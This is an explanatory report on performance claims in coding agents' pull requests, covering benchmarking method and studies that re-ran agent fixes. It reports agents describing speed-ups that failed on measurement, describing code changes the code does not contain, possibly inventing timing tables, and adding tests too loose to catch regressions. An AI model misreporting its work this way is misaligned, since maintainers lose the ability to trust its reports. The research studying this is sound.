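# Performance regressions from AI-proposed code changes, and why coding agents fail to measure before and after

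## How a code change is measured before and after

A coding agent is a language model that reads a software repository, edits its files and runs commands with little human help. It submits its changes as pull requests (PRs), which the repository's maintainers merge or reject. Many of these PRs are meant to make the software faster or use less memory. One rewrote a function that removes redundant file paths from a list in rsbuild, a build tool for web projects, with a claimed speed-up of two to seven times. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the old and new functions on the same inputs. The new one was slower at every input size and took two and a half times as long on 1,000 paths.

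That PR would have caused a performance regression if the maintainers had merged it. A performance regression is a change after which the same work takes more time, memory or other resources than before. Finding one requires comparing two versions of the code. Base is the code just before a proposed change, and head is the code with the change applied. The speed-up ratio is the time base takes divided by the time head takes to do the same work. A ratio of 2 means that head needs half as much time as base, and the rsbuild function's ratio of 0.40 means that head needs two and a half times as much.

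A workload is the set of inputs and requests that a program handles while it is being measured. A benchmark is a repeatable measurement of a program on a fixed workload. A profile records where a running program spends its time or memory, which helps an engineer decide which code is worth changing.

Performance includes more than speed. *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?* (Peng, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) lists nine dimensions of performance, including response time, memory, network traffic and energy. A cache, which stores a result for later use, usually reduces response time but uses more memory, so the same PR can improve the first measure and worsen the second.

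### Running the comparison

Measuring a code change starts with choosing the workload, because the same two versions can differ a thousandfold on one input and hardly at all on another. *Performance analysis of AI-generated code* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that splits a number into its prime factors. The human-written version tries divisors up to the square root of the number, while the version written by the model DeepSeek-Coder tries them up to the number itself. On 1,000,003, which is prime, the human version needs about a thousand trial divisions and the model's version about a million. On 1,048,576, which is 2 to the 20th power, both finish in about twenty steps because each factor they find shrinks the number, and the human version also computes a square root at each step. A benchmark that used only powers of two would therefore give no reason to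 prefer the human version.

Benchmarks also differ in scale. A microbenchmark calls a single function repeatedly, while an application benchmark sends realistic requests to the whole running program. In *The Early Microbenchmark Catches the Bug*, Japke, Witzko and colleagues (2023) built a small flight-booking service, introduced three slowdowns of adjustable severity and tested both kinds of benchmark. The microbenchmarks detected all three slowdowns at lower severity than the application benchmark did, and the application benchmark sometimes measured the slowed version as faster. Microbenchmarks are therefore more sensitive, but they can show that a function got slower without showing that users would notice.

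Base and head should then run on the same machine, with their runs interleaved, because processors change speed with temperature and rented cloud machines share their hardware with other people's jobs. If each run is slightly slower than the one before, the order base, base, head, head will make head look worse even if the two versions are identical. Qi and colleagues re-ran merged changes in the order base, head, head, base, which cancels out a steady drift because both versions have the same average position. For their application benchmark, Japke and colleagues ran both versions at once on one machine, each with an equal slice of the processor, so that any disturbance affected both. They ran the microbenchmarks in random order. Qi and colleagues report that in 2019 cloud measurements by Laaber and others, a 10% slowdown was detectable only when both versions ran on the same machine in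 random order.

Benchmarks discard the first runs unless they are meant to measure start-up time. Java and JavaScript engines compile the busiest parts of a program while it runs, and data has to load into fast memory, so early timings reflect warm-up as much as the work itself. It is harder to know how many runs to discard. A 2023 study by Traini and others ran 586 Java benchmarks and found that many did not reach a steady speed within the warm-up their own developers had configured.

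After the warm-up, three runs per version take little time and will reveal a large effect. They are nearly useless for small effects, which researchers commonly use 30 runs to detect. The figure to report is the median measurement for base divided by the median for head, because a single run interrupted by a backup job can shift a mean considerably but hardly affects a median.

Beside that ratio belongs an interval. A common recipe for it, the bootstrap, draws a fresh set of runs at random from the measured ones, allowing the same run to come up twice, and recomputes the ratio. After some thousands of such draws, the middle 95% of the answers form the interval. Where it falls decides what one may say about the change:

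- If the whole interval lies below 1, the change is a measured slowdown.
- If the interval includes 1, there is no measurable gain. This is a weaker statement than "the change does nothing", since more runs might have found a small effect.
- If the interval lies above 1 but short of the number in the PR, the gain is real and smaller than claimed.

A careful tester also runs base against base. The true ratio is then exactly 1, so any spread in the results is noise. If these runs give ratios between 0.96 and 1.04, a ratio of 1.03 for the head is not yet evidence of a gain. Japke and colleagues built such a control into their service as a slowdown with severity zero. Ding, Chen and Shang (2020), in *Towards the Use of the Readily Available Tests from the Release Pipeline*, got a similar check from tests that never executed the changed code. Some of these tests seemed to change speed anyway,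 and the largest false changes came from tests with random operations or frequent input and output.

### Bias that repetition does not remove

All of this deals with disturbances that vary from run to run, but not with a bias that is the same in every run. Mytkowicz, Diwan and colleagues (2009) showed how large such a bias can be in *Producing Wrong Data Without Doing Anything Obviously Wrong!* They tested whether the C compiler gcc produces faster programs at optimisation level O3 than at the level below it, O2. They ran twelve standard benchmark programs repeatedly on lightly loaded machines, and varied two things that seem unlikely to matter.

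Link order, the order in which the build process joins compiled files into a program, can change the measured effect of a compiler optimization. Across 33 link orders of a Perl interpreter, the effect of the compiler's O3 optimization level ranged from a 7% slowdown to an 8% speed-up. The size of the environment, a block of text settings that a Unix system gives every program when it starts, can also change the result. Lengthening a setting that the program never used changed O3's effect on a fluid-dynamics benchmark from a 12% slowdown to a 9% speed-up.

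Memory layout explains this effect. The system loads the environment ahead of the program's working variables, so a longer environment moves those variables to different addresses, and the processor handles some alignments faster than others. When Mytkowicz and colleagues kept the variables' starting address fixed, the effect disappeared for every program except the Perl interpreter, which also copies the environment into another part of memory.

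More runs would not have helped, because each of these results was reproducible and had a tight interval. A base-against-base control would also have missed the problem, because two identical copies share one layout, and the problem arises when a code change shifts the layout as a side effect. Mytkowicz and colleagues propose randomising the setup. They measured the Perl interpreter in 484 combinations of link order and environment size and found a speed-up of 1.007 ± 0.003. The real effect was therefore under 1%, but any single setup could have shown a speed-up or slowdown several times that size.

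These were extreme cases. For the median program, the gap between the best and worst link orders was 2 percentage points on the newer processor and 8 on the older, and both processors are long out of date. Link order is unlikely to explain a PR's claimed doubling in speed, but it could explain a claimed 3% gain in a compiled program. A single benchmark run, even a clean one, is not enough to confirm a gain that small.

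### From a faster function to a faster program

Suppose the measurement is sound and the changed function really is ten times as fast. How much faster is the program? Let base take 1 unit of time on some workload, and let p be the share of that time spent in the code that the agent changed. The remaining 1 − p stays as it was. If the changed code becomes s times as fast, its part shrinks from p to p/s, and head takes (1 − p) + p/s in total. Dividing base by head gives the speed-up of the whole program:

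**1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)**

Amdahl's law limits how much a program can gain from speeding up one part of it. If a function accounts for 2% of the running time and a change makes it ten times as fast, the changed program takes 0.98 + 0.002 = 0.982 of the original time, so it runs 1.8% faster. Doubling the speed of code that accounts for 60% of the time reduces the total to 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7, so the program runs 43% faster. If p is the fraction of the original running time spent in the code being changed, the overall speedup cannot exceed 1 / (1 − p), however fast that code becomes. Even deleting the 2% function would therefore make the program only 2.0% faster.

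| Share of time p | Speed-up of changed code s | Speed-up of whole program |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 10 | 1.018 |
| 0.02 | no limit | 1.020 |
| 0.60 | 2 | 1.43 |
| 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.97 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.53 |

A "10× faster" claim in a PR description can be true even when users can't detect any difference. Whether they can depends on p, the fraction of total runtime spent in the code being changed. Finding p requires a profile as well as the code, and the result holds only for the workload that was profiled. A part of the program with a large p may be the bottleneck, the part that limits the system's overall speed.

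The formula also applies to slowdowns. A change as bad as the rsbuild one, at 0.40, adds about 3% to the program's running time if the function accounts for 2% of that time, and an increase that small is easily lost in the noise of an application benchmark. If the function accounts for 60%, the same change nearly doubles the running time. The formula assumes that the changed code doesn't affect the speed of the rest of the program. A cache that fills up memory and slows everything around it breaks that assumption, and only a measurement of the whole program will show the slowdown.

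### Why a passing test suite is no evidence

Most repositories come with functional tests, which agents can run and which maintainers usually require to pass. A functional test feeds the code an input and compares the output with the expected one, so slow code passes if it returns the right answer. The test checks speed only if it sets a time limit, and these limits tend to be loose. In another rsbuild PR, Copilot, GitHub's coding agent, added a test that allowed 100 milliseconds for an operation on 100 paths. Qi and colleagues found that the operation took about 41 microseconds before the PR's improvement, so it could have become 2,000 times slower and still passed.

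Timing the existing tests before and after a code change can sometimes reveal its effect on performance. Ding and colleagues tried this on 127 performance problems that developers had already fixed in Hadoop, a system for processing large data sets, and Cassandra, a database. They ran each relevant test 30 times before and after the fix. About three quarters of the tests that executed the changed code showed no improvement in the resource concerned. The most common reason by far was an input too small to trigger the problem. In one test, a deliberate ten-second pause made up most of the 11.7-second running time and obscured the gain. Such tests would also miss a slowdown of similar size. For 102 of the 127 fixes, however, at least one existing test did show the full improvement. Detecting such a change requires someone to time the tests, repeat them and know which one to look at, which a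 routine pass-or-fail run doesn't do.

### Regressions in human code, and the first studies of AI-written code

Human developers also merge changes that slow software down. *An Exploratory Study of Performance Regression Introducing Code Changes* (Chen and Shang, 2017) examined 1,126 commits (recorded code changes) to Hadoop, running the affected tests 30 times for each. In 243 commits, or 21.6%, at least one test became significantly worse in response time, processor use, memory, disk reads or disk writes. In 93 commits, or 8.3%, at least one test had a significantly worse response time.

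The lower figure is safer. With five measures per test and the usual 5% significance threshold, chance alone could make identical code look worse on at least one measure in up to one test in eight, and the study's method did not compare the base code with itself. The later *PerfJIT* (Chen, Shang and Shihab, 2020) suggests a similar level. Response time got worse in 9% of its tests for Hadoop, 8% for the data-storage library OpenJPA and 2% for Cassandra.

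These results are not a fair comparison for agents' performance PRs, because most of the Hadoop regressions came from bug fixes whose authors hadn't claimed to make the code faster. A 2016 study by Selakovic and Pradel, which Qi and colleagues cite, is a closer match. It covered 98 changes that people had made specifically to speed up JavaScript programs, and 16% of them ran slower on at least one JavaScript engine.

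Early work on the speed of AI-written code tested single functions rather than whole PRs. Li and colleagues had four assistants, now several generations old (Copilot, Copilot Chat, CodeLlama and DeepSeek-Coder), solve short, self-contained programming problems, then compared the functions' running time, memory and processor use with those of human-written solutions. The generated functions were often correct but slower. The causes were like those in the prime-factor example: wasteful loops, poor algorithms, inefficient function calls and clumsy use of the language. Showing the models examples of these faults helped in most cases. Asking them to reason step by step did not help consistently and sometimes made the code slower.

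That design uses the human solution as the base because no earlier version of the code exists. In a real repository, a coding agent already has an earlier version it can run as the base.

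## What evidence agents attach to their performance changes

Peng and colleagues compared 1,130 performance PRs by agents with 1,130 by humans, all opened between December 2024 and June 2026, to see what evidence agents give that their changes make the code faster. Agents gave some evidence in 82.3% of their PRs, and humans in 80.6%. These rates are similar partly because the study counts an argument based only on the code as evidence. Benchmarks were less common, and over the whole period agents relied on them less than humans did.

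### AIDev and the two groups of PRs

The PRs come from repositories in AIDev, a public dataset of agents' PRs on GitHub. Li, Zhang and Hassan (2025) introduced it in *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*, with 456,535 PRs by five agents: OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. They found the PRs by searching for traces that each agent leaves. Devin opens PRs from its own bot account. Codex, Copilot and Cursor put their names at the start of the branch name. Claude Code adds a line that names Claude as co-author.

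The dataset has grown quickly, so results from different versions cover different months and agents. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) describes a release with 932,791 PRs up to August 2025. The version that Qi and colleagues used has 2.7 million PRs and a sixth agent, Google's Jules. Most research on performance uses a much smaller subset, the PRs in repositories with at least 100 GitHub stars. In the 2026 release, this subset contains 33,596 PRs from 2,807 repositories, with their code changes, comments and reviews.

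A language model labelled each of those PRs by purpose and marked only 340 as performance work. Opu, Asaduzzaman and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Agentic AI Systems Address Performance Optimizations?*, consider that too few because many PRs labelled "fix" or "feature" also aim to make something faster. Their search for words such as "optimize" and "latency" returned 10,894 PRs, but 92% of the ones they checked by hand were false hits. Using a language model as the classifier, they identified 1,221 PRs, which they grouped into 52 topics and ten broader categories. These range from compiler improvements and caching to user interface speed and the amount of text an AI feature sends to a model, so no single kind of benchmark would suit all of them.

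Peng and colleagues collected about 1.6 million PRs from the same 2,807 repositories, up to 1 June 2026. They counted a PR as an agent's only if there were signs that the agent had both written and submitted it, such as a known agent account or a branch with the agent's prefix. They excluded PRs with only an AI co-author line from both the agent and human groups, since that line may only mean that a person had help. The human group therefore consists of PRs with no visible AI involvement, which would include any where a developer pasted in a model's code without mentioning it.

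Peng and colleagues then used title prefixes and a language model to select the performance PRs. In a check against 100 PRs that one author had labelled by hand, about one in six of the selected PRs was not about performance. After removing PRs with unusable data, they kept all 1,130 remaining agent PRs and, for each calendar week, randomly drew as many human PRs as there were agent PRs. Without this matching, a habit that spread among all developers in 2026 could be mistaken for a trait of agents if a larger share of agent PRs than human PRs dated from that year.

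The matching does not extend to the repository or the programming language. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) warns that such pooled comparisons do not separate how agents behave from which projects adopt them. If agents are popular in projects without benchmarks, their PRs will contain fewer benchmarks even if each agent does what a human would do there.

### Four kinds of evidence

Peng and colleagues distinguish four kinds of evidence: benchmarks, profiles, static reasoning and informal testing. Static reasoning means arguing from the code, without running it, that the change is faster. A typical argument is that the new code goes through a list once, while the old code went through it once per item. Informal testing means the author reports that the program seemed faster when they tried it, but gives no figures or analysis.

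Static reasoning about a change can be correct without establishing whether the change helps in practice. In the prime-factor example, reading the code does not show how often large primes occur in real use. A profile can show that the changed code accounts for much of the running time, but a second measurement is needed to show that the new version is faster.

Three language models read each PR's title, description, comments, commit messages and code. A majority vote decided whether there was evidence and which kind was the main one. The models disagreed mostly over sentences about an expected improvement, which one model might take as the motive for a change and another as evidence that it worked. Among the PRs that had evidence, the main kind was as follows:

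| Main evidence | Agent PRs | Human PRs |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 46.1% | 57.2% |
| Static reasoning | 51.4% | 39.3% |
| Profile | 2.1% | 2.4% |
| Informal testing | 0.4% | 1.1% |

Benchmarks were the main evidence in about 37% of agents' performance PRs and 46% of humans', counting PRs that gave no evidence. The gap does not seem to come from different kinds of work, since in both groups about a third of the PRs changed how the program stores and accesses data, and about a fifth changed an algorithm.

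A text search found no performance figure for a reviewer to check in 49% of the agents' PRs with evidence and 48% of the humans'. The search did not cover screenshots or linked dashboards, which may be why it found no figure in a fifth of the PRs with benchmarks. Most PRs with figures reported only one measure, usually running time, and PRs that add a cache seldom mention how much memory it uses. Only about a third of the PRs with evidence gave a figure for a resource that their kind of change should improve, compared with the 24% expected if changes and resources were paired at random.

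Qi and colleagues found measurements even less often in 1,262 performance fixes by agents. The PR text reported a measurement for 15% of the fixes that changed at most one production file and for 20% of those that changed several. Only 11% of all fixes included a performance test or benchmark. Their data end in October 2025 and they selected PRs differently, so these shares don't contradict the 37%, but they are a reason not to assume it holds for other periods or samples.

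Reviewers may have little evidence to check, even for one of the better-documented fixes in that set. Devin rewrote a function that finds free appointment slots in the scheduling program Cal.com, and reported a drop from about 6 seconds to 70 milliseconds. It added a test with up to 2,000 date ranges and a two-second limit. A maintainer suggested lowering the limit to one second, and the project merged the PR 1.1 hours after it opened. Nobody reported repeating the measurement. The test would catch a return to the old six-second loop, but not a later change that lost most of the speedup while staying under the limit.

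### Evidence and merging

Maintainers merged 54.4% of the agents' performance PRs and 73.3% of the humans'. Among merged PRs, the median time to merge was 5 hours for the agents' and 19 hours for the humans'.

The data give little support for the idea that weaker evidence explains the lower merge rate. Qi and colleagues found that projects accepted 51% of agents' fixes that included a performance test and 58% of those with no test changes, a difference well within chance. If a performance test does not improve the odds of a merge, whoever runs the agent has little incentive to ask for one.

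Who decides whether to merge a PR may matter more. Opu and colleagues found that projects rejected 36.5% of agents' performance PRs, compared with 22.7% of their other PRs. Projects accepted low-level changes, such as compiler work, more often than changes to user interfaces. But Codex wrote over 90% of the low-level PRs, and it opens PRs from the account of the person running it, who usually also merges them. The high acceptance rate for low-level work may therefore partly reflect people approving PRs they had requested themselves.

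### Change between 2025 and 2026

Earlier results were much less favourable to agents. *How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?* (Peng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a pilot study from December 2025, found evidence in 128 of 280 agent PRs (45.7%) and 49 of 77 human PRs (63.6%). Among the PRs with evidence, benchmarks were the main form in 25% of the ag`PRs and 49% of the human PRs. Qi and colleagues still cited the 45.7% and 63.6% figures in September 2026.

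Those figures are too old to represent how agents behave now. The pilot's PRs date from August 2025 or earlier, and the larger study shows rapid change since then. Among PRs that included evidence in spring 2025, benchmarks were the main evidence in 31.6% of agents' PRs and 49.4% of humans'. A year later, the shares were 60.1% and 58.7%. Even the 46.1% in the table is an average over a period in which the agents' share nearly doubled.

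Peng and colleagues also fitted a trend to the individual PRs and found that the odds of a benchmark being the main evidence grew by a factor of 3.6 per year for agents but did not change for humans. Odds are the share with a benchmark divided by the share without, so at that rate a share of 31.6% (odds of 0.46) becomes about 63% (odds of 1.68) after a year. The 95% interval for the factor is 1.3 to 10, so it is fairly certain that the odds for agents rose, but uncertain how fast.

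The share of PRs with any evidence rose between the first and second halves of the study period, from 69.5% to 88.0% for agents and from 74.1% to 83.5% for humans. The larger rise for agents could be due to chance.

The gap between the pilot's 45.7% and the later 82.3% is also not a reliable measure of progress, because much of it must come from how the two studies chose and labelled PRs. The first half of the larger study covers roughly the same months as the pilot, yet its figure for agents is 69.5%. The pilot had only 83 human PRs before exclusions, and none of them reappears in the later sample. It took human PRs from repositories with at least 500 stars, but agent PRs from repositories with at least 100. Comparing spring 2025 with spring 2026 is safer because both figures come from the same method.

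### Clean-ups and changes that need a measurement

Some performance PRs don't need a benchmark. Deleting a calculation whose result nobody uses is unlikely to slow a program down, but the effect of a cache or extra parallel work depends heavily on the workload. Peng and colleagues therefore separated 290 clean-ups, such as removing dead code or duplicated work, from 1,791 changes aimed directly at a resource such as memory or network traffic.

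Humans gave evidence for 73.5% of clean-ups and 82.8% of other changes, while agents gave it for 83.0% and 81.7%. The gap between clean-ups and other changes is wider if we count only PRs that had both evidence and at least one figure. Humans provided both for 25.2% of clean-ups and 45.8% of other changes, and agents for 37.8% and 42.3%. The small differences between the agents' clean-ups and their other changes could be due to chance.

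Agents came close to humans in supplying evidence for the changes where measurement matters most, and the main difference is that agents supplied more evidence for clean-ups. The extra evidence is harmless in itself, but it suggests that agents add evidence out of habit rather than because a particular change is risky. Qi and colleagues note that each agent writes its descriptions to its own template, and a template with a section for performance results could produce this pattern. Peng and colleagues did not test that explanation.

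### Reported measurements and real ones

All these figures describe the text of PRs, so they miss any benchmark that an agent ran but didn't mention. More worryingly, an agent may report timings it never measured. Language models are trained on PRs that people wrote, including their tables of timings, and can produce a convincing table without running anything. One PR description in Peng and colleagues' pilot gave a speed-up of 7,400 times, with no benchmark code to support it. The number may be genuine, since some algorithmic changes do speed up code that much on large inputs, but a reviewer had no way to repeat the measurement.

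The rise in benchmark use is open to the same doubt. Agents may have measured more often in 2026 than in 2025, or they may only have become better at writing what a careful engineer would write. Peng and colleagues say their data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Research on whether PR descriptions match the code gives only limited reassurance. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) scored 23,247 agent PRs and flagged 1.7% as badly mismatched, with rates from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for Copilot. Among 432 full or partial mismatches classified by hand, the most common fault was describing changes that the code did not contain. But the score relies on rough cues, such as whether a PR that mentions tests changes a test file, and it missed nearly half of the real mismatches in a validation sample. The study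 also excluded PRs labelled as performance work, and its method would miss an invented timing attached to a real code change.

A reviewer can ask for the benchmark code, the workload and the raw output, which makes it harder to invent a result. Checking the claim still requires running the base and head versions again. When Qi and colleagues did that, many of the claimed gains did not hold up.

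## Fifty-three agent changes run again

Qi and colleagues re-ran 53 performance fixes written by agents, 23 that projects had rejected and 30 that projects had merged. Among the rejected fixes, 6 claims held, 4 held partly and 13 failed. Among the merged fixes, 18 achieved the claimed speedup, 3 achieved a smaller one, 6 showed no measurable gain and 3 made the code slower. The researchers chose the two sets differently and judged them by different rules, so we can't tell from these figures whether maintainers merge the better fixes.

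### From 71,677 pull requests to 1,262 fixes

The fixes come from the fourth version of AIDev, which has 71,677 PRs by six agents in repositories with more than 100 stars. To find the performance work, Qi and colleagues started with 80 sentence patterns that earlier researchers had derived from human bug reports, such as "takes too long" or "high CPU". Because agents' PRs describe remedies rather than symptoms, they added 28 patterns for phrases such as "lazy load". Two statistical models then scored each PR on its matched patterns and other words, and 7,660 PRs scored high enough to keep.

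Two language models then labelled each of these, and a third settled their disagreements. A PR counted only if its main change to the product's code was meant to reduce waste at run time, such as unnecessary computation, memory use or data access. This ruled out faster build pipelines and new features whose descriptions mention speed in passing. Manual review removed 351 of the 1,613 remaining PRs, leaving 1,262 fixes in 582 repositories. Spot checks suggest that the first filter missed about a tenth of the real fixes.

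Copilot wrote 488 of the fixes and Codex 438, so the results mostly describe those two agents. The data also end in October 2025, so the failure rates may not apply to current agents, which report benchmarks more often.

By the end of the data, 625 of the fixes had been merged, 480 had been closed without merging, and 157 were still open. The 480 closed PRs count as rejected, including 37 that Devin closed itself, as it does with its own PRs after a week without activity.

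### Rejected fixes that reported a measurement

For the first set, Qi and colleagues drew 30 rejected fixes whose descriptions reported a measurement. Seven could not run because they needed a live database or a very large build. For each of the other 23, an agent based on Claude Opus set up the base and head versions in a container and ran the same workload three times on each. The agent had the PR's text and the claimed numbers. It used the workload named in the PR or, if there was none, a test or benchmark from the fix. In 16 of the 23 cases it had neither and wrote its own workload.

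Let r_c be the speed-up ratio that the PR claims and r_m the ratio that the agent measured. The claim held if the measured improvement was at least half the claimed one:

**r_m − 1 ≥ ½ (r_c − 1)**

A claimed doubling therefore needed a measured ratio of 1.5, and a claimed tenfold speed-up needed 5.5. A claim without a number needed 1.2. The test is lenient, since a fix can pass with a gain well below the one claimed. Sixteen of the 23 fixes had a numerical claim, and only two of those achieved the claimed speed-up when measured. Across all 23, the median measured ratio was 1.02.

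Six of the 13 failures were slowdowns, including the rsbuild function that removes redundant paths. A change to the interface library taiga-ui was meant to draw only the tree branches the user has opened, but it still created all 1,110 nodes, and drawing took 18% longer. A time-zone change in Cal.com was 25% slower and lost half the available appointment slots for one time zone. A dragonfly PR that altered only constants was described as cutting processor use by 98%, but its ratio was 0.55. The two worst slowdowns were 80 times, from a query change in opteryx, and 57 times, from a cache in an add-on for the 3D program Blender.

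Five more fixes made no measurable difference, with ratios between 0.97 and 1.02. One of them, in softmaple, could not have affected performance, because building base and head produced byte-identical files. According to its description, the PR splits the program's code into smaller pieces, but it contains no such change. Comparing the built files would have shown that the claim was false, without any timing.

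The last two changes failed for reasons other than speed. A second cache in the same Blender add-on crashed the program before its benchmark could finish. In cosh, the new version was almost twice as fast as the old one, but the code lacked the reordering that the description gave as the reason. Qi and colleagues counted that claim as failed, although it would have passed on timing alone.

Three runs are ample evidence of a slowdown of 57 or 80 times but weak evidence of one of 18%. In taiga-ui, however, the count of 1,110 nodes shows independently of any timing that the fix did not work. The workloads are a bigger concern. Where the executing agent wrote its own, a failure means that the gain was absent on that workload, and the PR's author may have had another in mind. However, these workloads ran the changed code directly, without much unrelated work that could have hidden a gain.

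Some of the gains were real and large. A fix in sift cut memory allocations from 218 per operation to 27, and one in kibo cut a Gantt chart's redraws by a factor of 37. But two of the ten fixes whose claims held at least partly also broke something. The fix in vibetunnel, which shows a terminal in the browser, waits for a pause in the output before it sends an update. This cut updates by 75% on the PR's own workload, where output came in bursts, but when output arrived steadily there was no pause, and the display froze for four seconds. The other fix, in browser-use, made the analysis of a web page 1.19 times as fast but found only 1,334 of the page's 2,000 interactive elements, and skipping the rest would itself save time.

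### Merged fixes at three sizes

The second set had a more careful protocol. Qi and colleagues started from 216 merged fixes that changed at least one test file and picked 30 that a small program could exercise without a network, graphics processor, user interface or database. They ran the same operation at three sizes. The smallest was the size in the PR's own test, and the middle one was 10 to 100 times larger. The largest was the size the PR's claim referred to or, if there was none, the largest that base could handle in a few seconds. They ran each version 12 times at each size.

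The verdict depended on the largest size, where head had to be at least 5% faster than base in the median. The difference also had to be statistically significant and consistent across comparisons of every head run with every base run. If the PR claimed a number, the 95% interval for the speed-up ratio had to reach it.

| | Rejected fixes | Merged fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Fixes re-run | 23 | 30 |
| Selection | Random draw from fixes that reported a measurement | Chosen by hand from fixes that changed a test |
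| Workload | Written by the executing agent in 16 cases | One operation at three sizes |
| Runs per version | 3 | 12 at each size |
| Needed to pass | Half the claimed improvement, or a ratio of 1.2 if the PR gave no number | A consistent gain of 5%, and the claimed number if the PR gave one |

The median ratio was 1.8, so the typical merged fix in this set was a clear improvement. However, the figure of 18 out of 30 combines two standards, and PRs without a numeric claim were easier to confirm. Ten PRs included a numeric claim. Four of them reached the claimed number, three were faster but fell short of it, and three showed no gain or a loss. The other 20 only had to be 5% faster, and 14 of them were.

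The 5% threshold also means that a change with "no measurable gain" may still have produced a small one. One merged rsbuild PR claimed a 4% improvement, and it would have failed under this rule even if it had delivered exactly that.

Qi and colleagues warn that the set may exaggerate how often merged fixes fail. Small, self-contained changes were the easiest to test, and their gains are the most likely to disappear, for example because the compiler already makes the same improvement at run time. Still, the problem may not be confined to this sample. When Sehgal, Panahandeh and colleagues re-ran 82 agent PRs for a later study, *Below the Stopwatch* (2026), 32 were faster, 28 showed no clear change and 22 were slower.

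### Four keys or six hundred

Eight of the 30 merged fixes were slower than the base version at one of the three sizes, and five of the 18 that delivered a speedup did so only at the larger sizes. The clearest case is PR 127 in java-util, a collection of tools for Java programmers.

The PR changed how a compact map finds a key. A map stores values under keys, and a compact map saves memory by keeping its entries in a plain array while there are few. The old code checked the keys one by one. The new code uses binary search, which requires sorted keys. It checks the middle key, discards the half that cannot contain the target key, and repeats.

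With 600 keys, checking them one by one takes about 300 comparisons on average, and binary search takes at most ten. With four keys, both methods average two or three comparisons, but each step of a binary search takes more work because the program has to compute a midpoint and decide which half to keep. Static reasoning would favour binary search, which was 4.8 times as fast at 600 keys but 9% slower at four.

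Qi and colleagues counted the fix as delivered because they judged it at the largest size. The PR's own test used four keys, so an agent that had timed that test before and after the change would have seen a slowdown. According to DeRegnaucourt's documentation page *Class CompactMap&lt;K,V&gt;*, a compact map keeps at most 50 entries in its array by default and moves to a standard map beyond that, so an array can hold 600 keys only if someone has raised the limit. Most users will have between 2 and 50 keys, and the results at 4 and 600 do not show whether they gain.

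A better workload would have used maps with as many keys as those in real programs. Repositories usually don't record that number, which may be one reason agents choose sizes that are convenient for a test.

### Faster code that does something else

A speed-up ratio is meaningful only if base and head do the same work. To check this for the merged fixes, Qi and colleagues generated tests that reached the changed lines, ran them on both versions and recorded every input for which the outputs differed. They found differences in 24 of the 30 fixes. In ten, the difference was intended or harmless. For example, one parser now reports an error on an input that used to make it hang. In the other 14, the program's behaviour changed in a way that the fix's description does not mention.

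Ten of those 14 changes affected inputs that the function was supposed to handle. The new search in java-util missed a key if the program had inserted the keys in descending order, which the project later fixed. In elics, which stores the components that make up objects in a program, adding a 32nd type of component caused an error. A fix to a permission check let a failed condition on a subordinate role override a permission that its parent role had granted.

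In another case, a sensible optimisation to the Python library numbagg made some results less accurate. The PR sped up the calculation of covariance, a measure of how two series of numbers vary together. The safe method goes through the data once to find the averages and again to add up the products of the deviations from them. The new formula needs only one pass, because it subtracts the product of the two averages from the average of the products. If all the numbers are far from zero, this means subtracting one large number from another almost equal to it, and the rounding errors can be as large as the answer. Qi and colleagues measured errors of up to 13%. On data centred near zero, the two methods agree, so the new one appears to be faster with no loss of accuracy.

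The PRs' tests included none of the inputs that exposed these changes. Neither did the PRs' own benchmarks, in the cases where Qi and colleagues recorded the benchmark data. A benchmark would catch such a change if it compared the outputs of base and head as well as their running times, and if its inputs were varied enough.

### What a performance test has to do

A performance test should fail on base and pass on head. A test that passes on both would still pass if a later change undid the improvement. Running the test on base takes one extra command and is the simplest way to check that the test measures what the PR is meant to improve.

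Few tests in the merged set would have passed that check. In 28 of the 30 fixes, the PR's tests could run on base, and in 17 of those they passed there unchanged. Some of the others failed for reasons unrelated to speed, such as calling a function that did not exist yet. Only two of the 30 fixes had a test that failed on base because base was too slow or wasteful. In four fixes, including the one in java-util, the PR's tests failed even on the merged version.

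PR 6060 in rsbuild, which allows 100 milliseconds for an operation that takes 41 microseconds, shows why a test with a time limit so often passes on both the old and new versions. To tell them apart, the limit would have to be below 41 microseconds but above the new version's time. No project could use such a limit, because the test would fail whenever the machine was busy. Copilot chose a limit high enough to avoid false alarms, but too high to catch a real slowdown.

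A test can get around this by using a much larger input, so that the gap between the versions grows from microseconds to a noticeable fraction of a second. It can also time the old and new implementations side by side and check the ratio, which cancels out the speed of the machine. Or it can count something that does not vary between machines, such as database queries or memory allocations, though a correct count may still be irrelevant. A Copilot test for a cache in the Git program GitButler checked that two requests led to only one lookup, but it never displayed the list of branches that the PR was supposed to speed up.

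Input size affects whether a test detects a real change in performance. *Rethinking Code Performance Benchmarks for LLMs* (2026) examined benchmarks for the speed of AI-written code and identified 209 tasks where a manual check confirmed that a code change affects performance, but the benchmark's own tests showed no significant difference. Tests designed to put the code under load revealed differences the original tests had missed.

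Agents changed at least one test file in 37% of the 1,262 fixes, compared with 15% in an earlier study of 570 performance fixes by people, though that study covered different projects. Most of these test changes check functional behaviour or adapt old tests to the new code. A performance test or benchmark accompanied 140 of the fixes (11%). In 49 of these, it used a toy workload, and in 91, it ran as part of the project's automatic checks on each change.

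It is also not enough for tests to run the changed code. In ten of the merged fixes, the PR's tests ran every changed line that mattered for performance, yet eight of those ten did not deliver the intended performance improvement. Only four of the other 20 failed. Better coverage did not cause the failures. The fully covered fixes were mostly changes of one to five lines, which are easy to cover but rarely affect performance much.

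### What decides a merge

An agent's operator might still insist on measurements if maintainers asked for them, but maintainers seldom do. Reviewers requested a measurement in 13 of the 480 rejections (3%). Nobody gave a reason in 61% of rejections, and 37% were closed within a day without any human comment.

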